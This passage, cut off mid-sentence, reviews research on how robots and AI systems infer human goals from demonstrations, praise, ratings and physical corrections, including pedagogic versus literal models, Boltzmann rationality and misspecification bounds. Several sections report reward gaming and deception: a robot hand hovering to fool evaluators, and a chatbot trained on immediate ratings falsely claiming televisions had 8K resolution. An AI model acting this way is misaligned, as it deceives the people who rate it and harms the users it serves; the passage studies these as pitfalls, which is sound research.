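Milli and Dragan treat the person and the robot as players in a game with a shared payoff, U(H, R), where H is the person's way of acting and R is the robot's way of responding. The payoff could be the reward the robot goes on to earn or the accuracy of its guess about what the person wants. Starting from a literal person, H₀, they define the others by recursion:

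R_k = BR(H_k), and H_{k+1} = IR(R_k).

BR stands for "best response", which means that no other robot policy does better with that person. IR stands for "improving response", which means that the person does at least as well with R_k as she did when acting as H_k. She need not find the best way to teach, so the definition leaves room for human irrationality. R₀ is then the literal robot, H₁ the pedagogic person and R₁ the pedagogic robot. Three inequalities follow:

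- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ is an improvement on H₀ when the robot is R₀.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

Together they imply that U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), meaning that on any task, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

The grass example shows the whole ranking. Suppose half of all owners forbid the grass, and each robot sees one walk and then receives a penalty equal to the square of the probability it gives to the wrong answer.

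| Person | Robot | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan write that a pedagogic robot paired with a literal person "always" does worse than a literal robot paired with a pedagogic person, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) repeats the claim. But the inequalities also allow the two pairs to do equally well.

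A more serious limitation is that the comparison changes both the person and the robot. Pedagogic people are better partners to begin with, so some of the gap is due to them. A designer can choose only the robot, and needs to know how much each wrong assumption lowers performance with a given person. In the table, performance falls by 0.08 when the robot wrongly assumes that a literal person is teaching, and by 0.06 when it wrongly assumes that a pedagogic person is literal. The literal robot is therefore the better choice unless more than 60% of owners teach.

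The theorem does not guarantee that the losses are always ordered this way. Suppose instead that the robot is running an errand, and a short cut over the grass is worth 3 points if the owner allows it and −1 if she forbids it. After seeing her walk on the pavement, the literal robot still thinks the short cut is worth the risk, but the pedagogic robot does not. A wrong literal assumption then loses 0.5 points on average and a wrong pedagogic one loses 0.25, so the pedagogic robot is the better choice if more than a third of owners teach.

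### Demonstrations from real people

The theorem also assumes that people match one of the two models exactly. To see what happens when they don't, Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that the cognitive scientist Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks.

Each participant moved through small grids of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants in the literal group earned money only for their own points. Those in the pedagogic group also earned money for the points of a learner who would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid. This group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, apparently to show the learner which tiles were safe. Simulated robots then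 watched the demonstrations, starting with equal probability on all eight reward functions, and guessed the most probable one.

As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate with literal people than the literal robot was with people who were trying to teach. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when both watched people who were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safe conclusion is that the pedagogic robot gained nothing from assuming that people were teaching, even when they seemed to be. When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one, which suggests a fault in the model of how people teach.

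One possible problem is that some people in the pedagogic group weren't teaching. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the literal group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the pedagogic group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people taught and the rest were literal, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also simulated people who switched between the two styles from one step to the next. The pedagogic robot was 97% accurate when everyone used an even mixture, but its accuracy again fell to 90% when each person had the mixture that best fitted a real participant.

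This accounts for only part of the result, because a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Real people must also depart from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify, and the literal robot handled those departures better. This robustness is their main argument for the literal robot, and the evidence for it comes from one set of demonstrations in very simple grids.

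### Why better predictions can give worse inferences

Milli and Dragan found that the pedagogic robot's guesses did not improve when they gave it the mixture model, which predicted the participants' behaviour far better than either pure model. They then proved with a small example that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse at inferring goals.

Their example is easy to restate in terms of walks. Suppose three owners allow the grass, and two cross it while one takes the pavement. Six other owners forbid the grass, and two take the pavement while four go the long way round by the road. Two models both predict that owners who allow the grass cross it two-thirds of the time and otherwise take the pavement, but their predictions differ for owners who forbid it.

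| | Forbidding owners who take the pavement | Forbidding owners who take the road | Probability of the nine walks, given the goals | Probability of the nine goals, given the walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.0033 | 0.125 |
| Model 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.0008 | 0.148 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly and makes the nine walks four times as probable as Model 2 does, but a robot with an even prior infers the goals better with Model 2. Only the three pavement walks affect this comparison, because a walk on the grass or the road reveals the owner's goal under either model. Under Model 1, the pavement is equally likely for both goals, so the robot gives each walker's true goal a probability of 1/2, and all three true goals together a probability of (1/2)³ = 0.125. Under Model 2, the robot gives "she forbids the grass" a probability of 2/3, which is right for two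 of the three walkers, so the probability for all three true goals is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.148.

The example depends on a bad prior. Two-thirds of these owners forbid the grass, but the robot initially assigns that a probability of one-half, and Model 2's error happens to compensate. With the correct prior, Model 1 would score 0.148 and Model 2 only 0.128. Still, the warning applies to any feedback model that is not exactly right, which in practice means all of them. A designer who chooses a model by how well it predicts people is counting its predictions of everything they do, including habits that reveal nothing about what they want.

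### When it helps to assume a teacher

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot has its own safety problem, because a person may be unable to correct it in time. In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person places one more before the robot places the last. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

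A literal person who wants A must place her block at the side, while one who wants B does so half the time. If the robot's initial confidence in A is b, seeing a block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). If the robot starts out thinking A and B equally likely, this is 2/3, as with the pavement. But if b is below 1/3, its confidence in A stays below 1/2, so it puts its block on top and completes B. If the person puts her block on top, the robot puts its own at the side and also completes B. A person who wants A therefore cannot stop the robot from completing B when b is below 1/3, however rational the robot assumes her to be.

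A pedagogic robot assumes that the person has thought about how it will react. Someone who wanted B would avoid placing a block at the side, because doing so slightly raises the chance that the robot will build A. The robot therefore takes a block there as a sign that she wants A, and it approaches certainty as the level of rationality it assumes in her rises. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac conclude that such a robot gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate.

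The learner responds more to what people do, including things they did not mean as signals. A literal person who wants B and happens to start at the side will get A. The calculations use idealised people, so they don't show how often real builders would start at the side.

Literal interpretation also did badly in an experiment with language. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked 99 people to guide tourists picking mushrooms. For each tourist, the guide chose either an instruction to pick a particular mushroom or a description of how much a feature, such as spots, was worth. Some tourists would visit only the patch the guide could see, and others would go on to one or three unknown patches. Simulated learners then used the 2,772 messages to choose mushrooms in new patches.

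A literal learner earned 0.79 points per choice on average. Two learners that assumed the guide planned for a fixed number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91. A learner that inferred from each message how far ahead the guide planned earned 0.94, slightly more than one given the true number (0.93). The guides evidently did not plan exactly as the theory assumed, and the learner that inferred their planning from their messages did best.

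This is more encouraging than Milli and Dragan's failure to improve their pedagogic robot with a mixture model, perhaps because the guides picked messages from a short menu, which left the model fewer ways to be wrong than free movement around a grid. Assuming that the demonstrator is teaching also works well when the demonstrator is a program built to fit that assumption. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), an artificial teacher that avoided ambiguous demonstrations raised the accuracy of goal inference from 82% to 100%. This teacher and a learner that expected such teaching reached full success twice as fast as a naive teacher and a literal learner.

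### Praise as a message and praise as a reward

People also teach with praise and criticism, which a learner can misread in a similar way. It may treat praise as information about which action was right, or as a reward to collect. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested which kind of learner people assume they are teaching.

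The two learners can behave very differently. Suppose an owner is teaching a dog to follow a path into the house. She gives it 1 point of praise for every step towards the house, including the last step through the door, and a scolding worth −0.5 for every step back. A dog that treats her reactions as information learns to go inside. A dog that simply wants praise may not. When it is one step from the door, going in earns 1 point and ends the lesson, while stepping back and then forward earns a net 0.5 and still lets it go in afterwards.

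Let γ be the value to the dog now of a point it will receive one step later. Making the detour before going in is worthwhile if

−0.5 + γ + γ² > 1,

which is true when γ is above about 0.82. The dog is then in the same position as before, so it makes the detour again, and it never goes inside. This is a positive reward cycle. The owner could break it by praising only the dog's arrival or by scolding backward steps more severely.

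Ho and colleagues showed 39 people a virtual dog making single moves on a grid of nine tiles, which had a garden the dog was supposed to avoid and a path to a house. The participants responded to each move on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Thirty-six of them gave feedback that contained at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of moves that brought the dog back to where it started with a net gain in points. On average, a dog could earn 1.20 points by walking up the path and cutting back through the garden to its starting point. One group of participants rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another group of similar size rewarded any move that ended on the path, so a dog could earn points by pacing up and down.

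In another experiment, the dog improved over several days, whatever the participants did. They gradually praised it less for the steps along the way, but they did not stop. After the dog had done the task perfectly for seven days, the loop through the garden was no longer reliably rewarded.

The strongest evidence comes from three experiments, with 180 people each, in which the virtual learners actually learned from the feedback. All learned to stay on the path. Those that treated feedback as information also learned to enter the house, but those that maximised reward often stayed outside collecting praise, and people did not respond by praising them less. In general, the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the harder people found it to teach. The results were similar when the learner looked like a child instead of a dog.

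In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recruited 791 people to train virtual dogs on a row of four tiles. People taught fairly efficiently when the dogs gave little weight to future rewards (a small γ), but less efficiently when γ was larger. An ideal teacher who knew how each dog learned would need about 11 steps on average whatever the value of γ, so the difference came from what people assumed about the dogs.

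A dog that goes in loops to earn praise has learned the wrong lesson, and its owner's sincere praise reinforces it. The dog predicts the praise correctly but has no belief about what its owner wants, so this isn't quite entrenchment.

There is also some evidence that people interpret punishment they receive as a message. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something. The message can be the opposite of the obvious one. Ho and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which learners who thought a teacher knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, since praise from such a teacher may suggest low expectations.

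### From demonstrations and praise to corrections

The manager's assistant could go wrong in the same way as the dog. Suppose it counts thanks as +1 and a correction as −1. Since the manager corrects 60% of its warnings and thanks it for 40%, each warning earns −0.2 on average, and saying nothing earns 0. The assistant stops giving warnings, as it did when it concluded that the manager disliked criticism, but this time without concluding anything about him. If Ho and colleagues' results carry over, the manager meant each correction as a comment on one warning and would be surprised that his corrections had discouraged others.

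Milli and Dragan's theorem applies unchanged to corrections, because it covers every game with a shared payoff. The experiments are harder to extend. Ho and colleagues' participants had to respond to every move, whereas an overseer usually decides whether a mistake is worth mentioning. That decision depends partly on the learner's record. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Without corrections, the arm would have succeeded 75% of the time for some participants and 25% for others. People were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot and to give unnecessary ones to the competent robot, although the researchers had told them that it was learning from their corrections. The literal and pedagogic models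 in the grid experiment do not account for this effect.

People who can say whatever they like may seldom correct specific actions. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, paired 208 people as teachers and learners in a game about collecting coloured objects. Teachers gave general praise or criticism in 63% of rounds and described which objects were valuable in 34%. They named the actions the learner should have taken in only 6%, probably because the best route was hard to put into words. They mostly described the objects at first and switched to praise and criticism as the learner improved, so a remark like "good job" tended to come from a teacher who thought the main lesson was over.

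## Treating people as noisily rational

A learner usually assumes that people's mistakes are independent and random, as the Boltzmann formula does, whether it reads people literally or as teachers. But many human mistakes repeat. Someone who never plans far ahead makes the same kind of mistake every day, and a learner that expects only random mistakes treats each repetition as new evidence of what that person wants.

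### A short-sighted walker

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a walker on a small grid of slippery ice with two prizes, each worth between 0 and 4 points to her. She plans at most four steps ahead. The bottom prize is within that range and the top one is not, so she heads for the bottom whatever the top prize is worth. A Boltzmann-rational walker would do this only if the bottom prize were worth at least nearly as much as the top one. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality therefore mistakes her short-sightedness for a preference.

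Suppose one prize is worth 4 points to her and the other 1, and the robot starts with even odds on which is which. It ignores distance and assumes β = 1, so it expects her to pick the better prize 95% of the time. When she walks to the near prize, the robot's odds that it is the better one rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, which makes the robot 95% confident. After three such walks the odds are about 8,100 to 1. But she would have taken the same path if the values had been reversed, so her walks contain no information about which prize she values more. If the far prize is the better one, the robot is now nearly certain of the wrong answer.

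The robot would now do better if it had never watched her. Chan and colleagues score a robot by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the person's true goal, so lower is better. A robot that keeps its even prior scores 0.69. After one walk, the Boltzmann robot scores 0.05 if the near prize is better and 3.05 if the far one is, for an average of 1.55. After three walks, its average rises to 4.5.

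Assuming that people behave more noisily only slows this down. At β = 0.1, the robot needs ten walks to become as confident as it previously became after one. Horter and colleagues propose a more promising approach for RLHF, lowering β only for the comparisons that a bias has probably distorted. The undistorted comparisons then count for relatively more, which can change which belief the learner favours.

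Chan and colleagues tested the problem more widely by simulating people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. They used simulations because nobody can check a robot's guess against a real person's true goals. In random environments with 64 possible goals, a robot with a correct model of the person lost more with some kinds of irrationality than others, but these differences were far smaller than the loss from wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality. That assumption could leave the robot worse off than if it had kept its prior.

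A robot with a correct model of a person's irrationality can learn more from her than it would if she were perfectly rational. This was true of seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at some degree of each. Suppose the far prize is always worth 4 points and the near one is worth either 1 or nothing. A far-sighted walker goes to the far prize in both cases, so her path reveals nothing about the near one. A short-sighted walker takes the near prize if it is worth anything, so a robot that knows she is short-sighted learns its value from her path.

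Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of drivers merging into traffic, with four possible goals. Guessing evenly among the goals gives a log loss of 1.39. A robot scored 1.38 after watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, so it had learned almost nothing about the driver's goal. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the robot scored 0.69.

A designer does not need to know exactly how short-sighted people are. In many of the simulations, a robot given the kind of irrationality but not its degree did much better than one that modeled people as Boltzmann-rational. These results come from small artificial worlds and one driving task, and each simulated person had a single, well-defined bias. Real people have several biases at once, which makes it harder to identify even the kind of irrationality correctly.

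Laidlaw and Dragan reject the assumption that mistakes are independent. In their model, a person chooses a whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, with probability proportional to the exponential of β times the policy's expected reward, and then sticks to it. In the earlier example of the walk to work, the model predicts that a person who has taken the longer route will take it again. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, it predicted real players far better than the ordinary Boltzmann model did, and about as well as a model trained on much more data from that game. These experiments took the players' goal as known, so they do not show how well the method infers goals. In the walker example, it would at least limit the robot's overconfidence. A robot that assumed she had chosen one habit and kept to it would be 95% confident after her first walk and would stay there,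 since later walks would add no new evidence.

### Small errors in the model, large errors in the goal

Every model of human behaviour is at least slightly wrong, so designers need to know whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the goal a learner infers. Hong and colleagues proved one theorem suggesting that the error in the goal may be large and another suggesting that it will usually be small. Both theorems concern a learner that picks the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the goal under which its model makes the observed behaviour most probable.

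The pessimistic theorem applies wherever actions can vary continuously. For any set of observed actions and any assumed model of people, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as you like and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones. The learner's squared error in inferring that person's goal is more than half the largest possible.

For example, suppose a robot watches a woman set a dimmer switch, anywhere from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), to learn whether she likes bright or dim light. A person who likes bright light gets a points from setting a, and one who likes dim light gets 1 − a. The woman likes dim light and follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, except that she is a billion times as likely as the formula predicts to choose a setting in the top trillionth of the range. This strip is so thin that she lands in it only about once in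 1,700 tries, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her behaviour and the model is about 0.01. But if the only setting the robot sees lies in that strip, its best guess is that she likes bright light.

Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the actions that the learner happens to see. In this example, more observations would correct the mistake. A setting of a changes the robot's log-odds that she likes bright light by 2a − 1. Her settings average about 0.42, so the log-odds fall by about 0.16 per observation on average.

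The optimistic theorem puts a limit on the average error:

E[ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × E[ D_KL( π*(·|s; θ*) ‖ π̃(·|s; θ*) ) ]

Here θ* is the person's true goal, written as one or more numbers, and θ̂ is the goal the learner infers. The person's real behaviour in situation s is π*, and the learner's model of it is π̃. The left-hand side averages over the data the learner might see, and the right-hand side averages over the situations the person gets into. Halving the model's divergence from real behaviour halves the limit on the squared error.

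The theorem assumes that behaviour is strongly log-concave in the goal. If the logarithm of the probability of any action is plotted against the goal, the curve must bend downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c, so it has at most one peak. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding will never make them switch to vanilla. More generally, once an increasing reward has made an action less attractive, increasing the reward further does not make that action more attractive again.

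Even simple situations can break this rule. Suppose a corridor leads to a choice between two prizes worth θ and 10 − θ, while another route leads to a prize worth 6. Taking the corridor is best only if θ is below 4 or above 6. Someone who takes it might therefore have either of two very different goals, and a small error in the model can switch the learner's estimate from one to the other.

To derive the limit, suppose the learner has plenty of data, and let d be the distance between the inferred goal and the true one. By log-concavity, the inferred goal fits the data better than the true goal by at least (c/2)d² per observation. No goal can make the model predict a person better, on average, than a perfect description of her would, and with the true goal the model predicts worse than that description by exactly the divergence. The inferred goal's advantage therefore cannot exceed the divergence,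 so d² is at most 2/c times the divergence.

For example, suppose a robot learns what desk height a man prefers by watching him adjust his desk. The robot assumes that his settings scatter around his preferred height with a standard deviation of 1 cm, but he habitually sets the desk 1 cm too high. The divergence is 0.5 and c is 1, so the theorem limits the error to 1 cm, which is exactly the error the robot makes in the long run. If he habitually set the desk 0.5 cm too high, the robot's long-run error would be 0.5 cm.

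The theorem limits how wrong the learner can be but not how confident it becomes. After 100 adjustments, the robot's estimate is still about 1 cm too high, which is ten times its standard error of 0.1 cm. Further adjustments will make the robot even more confident. A learner can therefore become entrenched in a small error even when every condition of the theorem holds.

Entrenchment in a large error also requires that the model be badly wrong about how a person with the true goal behaves, that behaviour hardly depend on the goal (so c is small), or that log-concavity fail. The manager's assistant has a badly wrong model, since even with the true goal the model's divergence from the manager's real behaviour is 0.75. If dislike of criticism runs from 0 to 1 and the expected rate of corrections rises evenly from 10% to 80%, c is about 0.6 and the limit on the squared error is 2.5. The largest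 squared error possible on that scale is 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out any error. The robot watching the short-sighted walker has a similar problem when the far prize is better, because its model gives her actual choice a probability of only 5%.

Hong and colleagues measured the error in three grid worlds, where simulated people walked towards a goal past lava and a smaller, closer prize. Their moves went astray 30% of the time, and a robot inferred how much the goal was worth. Some of the simulated people underestimated the risk of going astray, and others cared too little about the future. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew as the robot's model diverged from the simulated people's behaviour, and small divergences produced small errors.

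These simulations matter because the theory alone guarantees very little here. Hong and colleagues also derived a limit on the divergence that short-sightedness can cause, but it can be too high to be useful. For a grid with five possible actions and a top reward of 3, the limit is 1,200 if the robot assumes that people value the next step's reward at 98% of the current step's and they really value it at 90%.

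They next tested Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and had the robot infer the pad's position. The pattern held for simulated pilots who misjudged their engines and for others who were still learning to fly. Finally, they collected flights by ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, and trained a program to imitate them. As the researchers changed the robot's model of the pilot step by step from a near-perfect one to this imitation, the error in the inferred position shrank. These results are encouraging, but in all of these tests the robot had to infer only one number, and the researchers measured its best guess rather than its confidence.

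People who are still learning also pose a theoretical problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who assumes only that a person's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can in general work out the person's favourite action in each situation, but not how she ranks the others. Assuming she is Boltzmann-rational does give a guarantee about the rest of her ranking, but a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every option, which a beginner doesn't.

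Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion than Hong and colleagues. They object to measuring error by the squared distance between two sets of numbers, because if all the rewards in a goal are tiny, reversing every sign produces the opposite goal at almost no distance from the original. They instead count two goals as the same if both give the same ranking of every possible way of acting. They also consider log-concavity an obscure condition that may not hold in ordinary cases.

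By this measure, even the smallest error about how much a person discounts the future can lead to a very wrong goal. Suppose a woman gains 900 points by entering a shop and loses 1,000 by leaving it one step later. If she values the next step's points at 90%, the two cancel out and she doesn't care whether she goes in. A robot that assumes 91% and has the correct figure for leaving would infer from her indifference that entering is worth 910 points. With her real discounting, that goal would give each visit a net gain of 10 points. If nothing else she cares about is worth as much, a robot acting on this goal would keep sending her into the shop. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about how the world responds to a person's actions.

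Getting β wrong does no such harm, because it multiplies every value by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. This holds when the learner knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation, as Skalse and Abate assume. The robot in the rug example had seen only one choice, so the assumed β decided whether it thought the rug probably mattered.

The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate allow for every possible goal, including ones with huge rewards that cancel out only at one exact discount rate, while Hong and colleagues' robots had just one unknown number. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible goals might avoid some of the damage, as long as the true goal is still included. A designer who knows roughly what people might want can therefore use a less accurate model of how they behave.

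### Honest evaluators who are mistaken about the facts

The short-sighted walker plans badly, but a person can also plan well and give honest feedback while being wrong about what is happening. A learner that assumes she has the facts right will treat the effects of her mistake as evidence about her goals.

In an example from 2017, evaluators watched a robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball. It learned instead to hover in front of the ball, which looked like grasping from the camera's angle, and the evaluators approved. Lang and Forré discuss this case in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) and argue that a learner should treat feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. They represent a belief as a list of features, each with a strength.

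Suppose an evaluator rates a clip by adding up the value she places on each feature, weighted by how strongly she believes it is present. She rates a clip of the hovering hand at 1 because she believes the hand is holding the ball. A learner that treats her rating as a response to what really happened assigns hovering a value of 1, and every further approval supports that value. If the learner instead treats the rating as a response to her belief, it assigns the value of 1 to grasping, and her mistake about this clip does not mislead it.

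The second learner still can't learn about things evaluators never notice. If nobody spots the security holes in any of the programs they rate, holes have zero strength in every belief, and the ratings contain no information about how much people mind them. A designer would also have to know what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can model these beliefs precisely or even list the features people use. They suggest using a large pretrained AI model to help build a belief model broad enough to include the true one. Their work is theoretical, so we don't yet know whether this is practical.

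An AI system can also cause the false beliefs that people base their feedback on. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers in *RLHS*. A shopper who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make that prediction more optimistic by exaggerating. One chatbot that learned from such ratings told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution he needed, when neither did.

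Liang and colleagues instead simulate what the customer buys and whether it meets his needs, then collect the rating. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). The simulated outcome does not depend on the chatbot's claims about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the outcome look better than it is. In training, a large language model played both the customer and the judge.

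The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots in an online experiment. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

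| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same, although one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. For that chatbot, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between immediate ratings and true utility, so people's honest ratings were almost useless as a guide to how well it had served them.

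As the chatbot trained longer on immediate ratings, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose but their true utility fell. This resembles entrenchment, but the researchers measured only the chatbot's behavior, not its assumptions about its customers. It is safer to say that more training reinforced the wrong behavior.

Evaluators can also be wrong about the learner's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and much worse for a clumsy one, so an evaluator's preference depends on how well she thinks the car drives. A learner that ignores this may mistake her doubts about its driving for a dislike of short journeys.

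They simulated evaluators with different beliefs about an agent that had to cross a grid with cliffs. When the agent always moved as intended, it averaged 7.92 points with an evaluator who knew this and 3.47 with one who thought half its moves were random. When half its moves were random, it averaged −7.36 with an evaluator who knew this and −8.45 with one who thought it always moved as intended. But when 10% of its moves were random, it learned more from evaluators who thought it always moved as intended (3.11 points) than from those who knew the truth (1.47).

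Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs. They showed one group a video of a self-driving car driving well, a second group a video of it crashing, and a third group no video. All three groups then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove either faster or more cautiously. The group that saw the crash preferred cautious driving more than the group that saw good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, each group had 46 people, and neither video group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

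In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) looked at beliefs about how the world works, and at corrections and interventions as well as preferences. In a randomised experiment, 211 people, most of them students, helped an elf plan a path across a grid to a cookie without falling into holes. Half read that the ground was firm and the edges were safe, and the rest read that the tiles were slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Everyone had the same goal. Participants never saw the elf move, so they could not learn from the results.

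Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a path close to the edge and then gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two paths, corrected a path by dragging points on it, and interrupted a planned path by placing obstacles, which stood in for an off switch and forced Elfie to replan. The researchers measured how closely the resulting paths matched the best route for slippery ground rather than for firm ground.

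Reading that the ground was safe moved people's feedback towards the firm-ground routes by about one standard deviation. The shift was about the same size whether the pictures showed grass or ice. People's ratings of the danger accounted for a little over half of the shift on grass and about a third on ice. Some of the rest may come from people doing what they thought the instructions hinted at. The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, which suggests that a designer cannot avoid the problem by replacing comparisons with corrections or an off switch.

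Shaheen and colleagues did not train a robot on this feedback, but a small calculation shows what one might learn. Suppose the ground is firm and the robot knows this, but its overseer thinks the ground is slippery. She therefore always picks a detour of six extra steps, each of which loses her 1 point. The robot considers only two explanations, neither of which is her mistaken fear of slipping. She may simply want the cookie quickly, or she may dislike edges so much that taking a path along them loses her 12 points. With β = 0.5, the robot expects her to choose the detour 5% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. Each honest choice therefore multiplies the odds that she dislikes edges by about 20, as each walk did for the short-sighted walker.

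She might change her mind if she saw the robot walk safely along an edge. But Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may never let the robot try this. If she stops it whenever it nears an edge, she keeps believing the ground is slippery, and the robot becomes more confident that she dislikes edges.

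## Physical corrections, interventions and silence

A robot can misread even an overseer who has her facts right if it cannot represent her reason for correcting it. This happens easily with physical corrections, because a push on a robot's arm shows where the person wants the arm to go but not why.

### From a push to a new goal

Most robot arms treat a push as a disturbance. They give way, then return to their planned path when the person lets go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) argues that a robot should instead treat a deliberate push as evidence that its plan is wrong. The paper's robot scores a path using a weighted sum of a few features, such as how close a cup stays to the table. The weights are its estimate of what the person wants.

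After a push, the robot bends its planned path smoothly through the new position and assumes that the person would prefer the bent path. It then changes its weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of bent path − features of planned path)

The number α sets the size of the step. The robot plans the rest of the task with the new weights, so a single push towards the table can keep the cup low until the trip ends.

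The rule comes from applying the Boltzmann formula to whole paths. After some approximation, the robot's best estimate is the set of weights θ that maximises

θ·ΔΦ − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / (2α),

where ΔΦ is the difference in features between the two paths. The first term rewards weights that make the bent path score higher than the planned one, and the second penalises large changes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule.

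A harder push bends the robot's path further and so changes the weights more. But in the 2025 study of people supervising robots by Wang and colleagues, force was only weakly correlated with precision (0.01 to 0.18, depending on how the robot behaved).

People also change features by accident when they correct a robot, for example by tilting a cup as they lower it. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a version that updates only the feature the person most probably meant to change. This stops the robot from learning from some accidental changes, but it can still choose only from the features it has.

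### When the real reason is missing

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when a person corrects a robot for a reason that is not among the features the robot can consider. In one example, the robot could consider only a cup's distance from the table, and a person pushed its arm to keep the cup upright. The pushes also changed the cup's height, so the robot adjusted the weight it gave to height, and its path began to oscillate.

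Suppose a robot can consider a cup's distance from a laptop but not its distance from people. The robot's owner, sitting beside the laptop, pushes the cup away from her clothes. This happens to raise the cup's average distance from the laptop from 20 to 30 centimetres. With α = 5 and distances in metres, the weight on avoiding the laptop rises by 0.5, and a second similar push adds another 0.5.

As long as the laptop stays beside her, nothing exposes the mistake, because a robot that avoids the laptop also avoids her. If she moves the laptop to the other side of the table, the robot will swerve away from it and towards her. She will then push the cup back towards the laptop, which lowers the weight again. The robot's mistaken belief therefore grows stronger only while she would push the same way whether her real reason or the robot's explanation were true. The theorem that limits a learner's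 average error does not apply here, because it assumes that the true goal is among those the learner considers.

### Situational confidence

Bobu and colleagues address this by having the robot estimate how well any available goal explains what the person did, and learn less when none does. They call this estimate situational confidence and represent it with β, which measures how reliably people choose the better option. Most robots hold β fixed, but theirs considers every combination of goal and β. If a demonstration makes no sense under any goal, low values of β become the most probable. At β = 0, all behaviour is equally likely under every goal, so the robot learns nothing about the goal from the demonstration.

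This calculation is too slow to run during a push, so for corrections the robot uses a short cut based on how efficient the push was:

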